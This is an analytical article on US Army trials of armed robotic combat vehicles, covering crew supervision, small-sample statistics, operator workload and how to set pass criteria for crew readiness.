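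Even after substantial training, the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand. Brewer and colleagues suggest that technical problems and a speed limit in autonomous mode made them reluctant to use it. The gunnery scores are therefore good evidence that some crews could fight with a remote vehicle, but weak evidence that they could supervise one that drove itself. Gunners rated the robot's self-driving poorly although they hadn't used it to control the vehicle, and the researchers think the operators may have influenced their ratings.

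Brewer and colleagues also counted words in transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 4 percent of the crew's speech in the lowest-scoring run and roughly 6 to 8 percent in the others. The researchers think the share of these words may indicate how well a team is working. The low share may also be a result of poor performance, because a crew that can't find a target has less to describe.

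### What four crews can show

Four crews are enough to reveal common faults. A fault that troubles half of all crews has a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of troubling at least one of the four.

Four crews are far too few to predict how many other crews would succeed. If success means qualifying in at least six of the seven engagements, three of the four crews succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One crew had most of the failures, so treating the 28 engagements as independent would give a misleadingly narrow range of 63 to 94 percent for the chance of qualifying in an engagement.

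The trust averages are also hard to interpret. One is 1.57, which four whole-number ratings can't produce. The operators' averages fit seven answers and the gunners' fit six, but only eight soldiers filled those two jobs. Some apparently answered more than once or in both roles, so there were fewer independent opinions than answers.

Earlier evidence was more limited. An October 2018 live-fire trial in the Army's Wingman program, which also paired crews with armed robots, had only two crews, one of soldiers and one of Marines, according to the abstract of an Army Research Laboratory report.

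### The larger trial at Fort Hood

The 2022 trial at Fort Hood had six control vehicles and 12 robots in four platoons, three times as many vehicles as at Fort Carson. Aliotta reports that soldiers trained on the equipment and carried out reconnaissance and security missions against troops from the 3rd Cavalry Regiment, who played the enemy. These troops could surprise the crews in ways that aren't possible on a gunnery range.

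Each control vehicle still had two robots, so the larger trial tested how a bigger unit could use them without increasing the number each vehicle controlled. The Army had concluded from the Fort Carson trial that a two-person crew could move, shoot and communicate, but would need technology to reduce its mental workload on long missions. It also wanted more reliable control links, steadier sensors and weapons, and better autonomous driving.

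The Fort Hood trial could have shown how much each of these had improved, but the Army does not appear to have published any scores, workload ratings or takeover counts from it. Aliotta's article instead gives the impressions of a network specialist, who said that soldiers were starting to feel comfortable using the robots for risky reconnaissance and were talking about carrying fewer people on missions.

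After trials at Fort Irwin in 2024, the Army expected to need five soldiers (a driver and two pairs of operators) in one control vehicle for every two robots. Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required to maneuver Army’s early Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2024) reports that this proved too few in later testing in July, when the cavalry had to add a third control vehicle to operate four robots. If each vehicle carried five people, the crew rose from 10 to 15. A crew that seems large enough in one trial can prove too small in the next, so the Army should repeat a successful trial under different conditions before it fixes the crew size.

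### What makes supervision look better than it is

Trials of prototypes usually have expert helpers nearby. At Fort Hood, engineers and technicians collected soldiers' feedback and a specialist maintained the network, according to the U.S. Army's *Cavalry troopers explore future of robotics at Fort Hood*. If an engineer restarts a frozen radio in two minutes, analysts should record that the engineer fixed it and estimate how long the crew would have needed alone. If a safety crew stops a vehicle before the operator reacts, analysts should record a hazard that the operator did not catch.

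The people who built the system also shouldn't decide whether it passed. The U.S. Army planned for a third party to evaluate its crews and robots and brief senior leaders on the findings, according to its article *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*.

An operator with no other duties, like the XUV's operators, can give a vehicle attention that it won't get in the field. During gunnery at Fort Carson, the control vehicle crews had little to do with the robots' driving or weapons, so the scores are poor evidence of the demands on the crews. A trial should include orders, radio traffic and threats to the control vehicle, and some missions should last long enough for the crew to get tired.

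People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so an operator who sees one every two minutes may do much better than one who waits two hours. A larger share of alerts are also real when targets are frequent, which gives the operator more reason to answer them quickly.

A good radio link may depend on a position that would be too dangerous in combat. At Fort Irwin, control vehicles had to stay close to their robots to keep the link, Breaking Defense reports. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman warned that such vehicles are very vulnerable within range of direct fire. The U.S. Army's *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (2021) describes a separate radio experiment that engineers ran in New Jersey to prepare for Fort Hood. Fixing the radios first makes sense, but the trial should then place the crew at a realistic distance and interrupt the link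 as often as the unit expects in use.

Average workload can look low even when an operator is overloaded for several minutes. According to the abstract of *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, the swarm commander's workload estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", although only 3.2 percent of them indicated overload. In a two-hour mission, that is almost four minutes. This may do no harm if it is scattered over the mission a few seconds at a time, but the unit could lose a vehicle if it comes all at once. In the sample log, the operator was occupied for only 23 percent of the half hour, but for 83 percent of the five minutes from 10:17 to 10:22 (250 of 300 seconds). During those five minutes, the planted tank went almost three minutes without her attention.

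### Writing a pass criterion

After the Fort Carson experiment, Brigadier General Ross Coffman told reporters that it was "100% successful because we learned", Roque reports. Learning is a reasonable aim for an early experiment, but a trial that counts as a success whatever happens can't show whether a crew is ready. Before the first run, the army should write down each measure, its limit, the period it covers and how many crews must meet it.

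The table gives an example for one operator and applies it to the sample log.

| Measure | Limit | Sample log |
|---|---|---|
| Time occupied over the whole mission | At most 50% | 23%: pass |
| Time occupied in the busiest five minutes | At most 80% | 83%: fail |
| Longest wait before the operator opens a target alert | 60 s | 170 s: fail |
| Planted targets found | At least 8 of 10 | 1 of 2: too few to judge |
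| Hazards caught only by the safety crew | None | 1: fail |

This operator would have passed a test based only on the mean. Each limit should be based on what the crew has to do. In the busiest five minutes, a limit of 80 percent leaves the operator 60 seconds, enough to check three more alerts at 20 seconds each. The limit on waiting matters because a tank moving at 5 m/s travels 300 meters in a minute and may be out of sight before the operator looks.

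Analysts should find the busiest five minutes by sliding a five-minute window along the log. If they use fixed blocks, the busy spell in the example is split between 10:15–10:20 and 10:20–10:25. Those blocks come to 57 and 27 percent, so the operator would pass. Analysts should repeat any run with a gap in its log, because the recorder may fail in the same minute as the vehicle.

The criterion must also include how many crews have to pass. To be 95 percent confident that at least 80 percent of similar crews would pass, an army that allows no failures must test 14 crews, since 0.8¹⁴ is just under 5 percent. If it tests four crews and all pass, it can be 95 percent confident only that at least 47 percent of similar crews would. It could still use the vehicle on that evidence, but with a safety crew nearby while it tests more crews.
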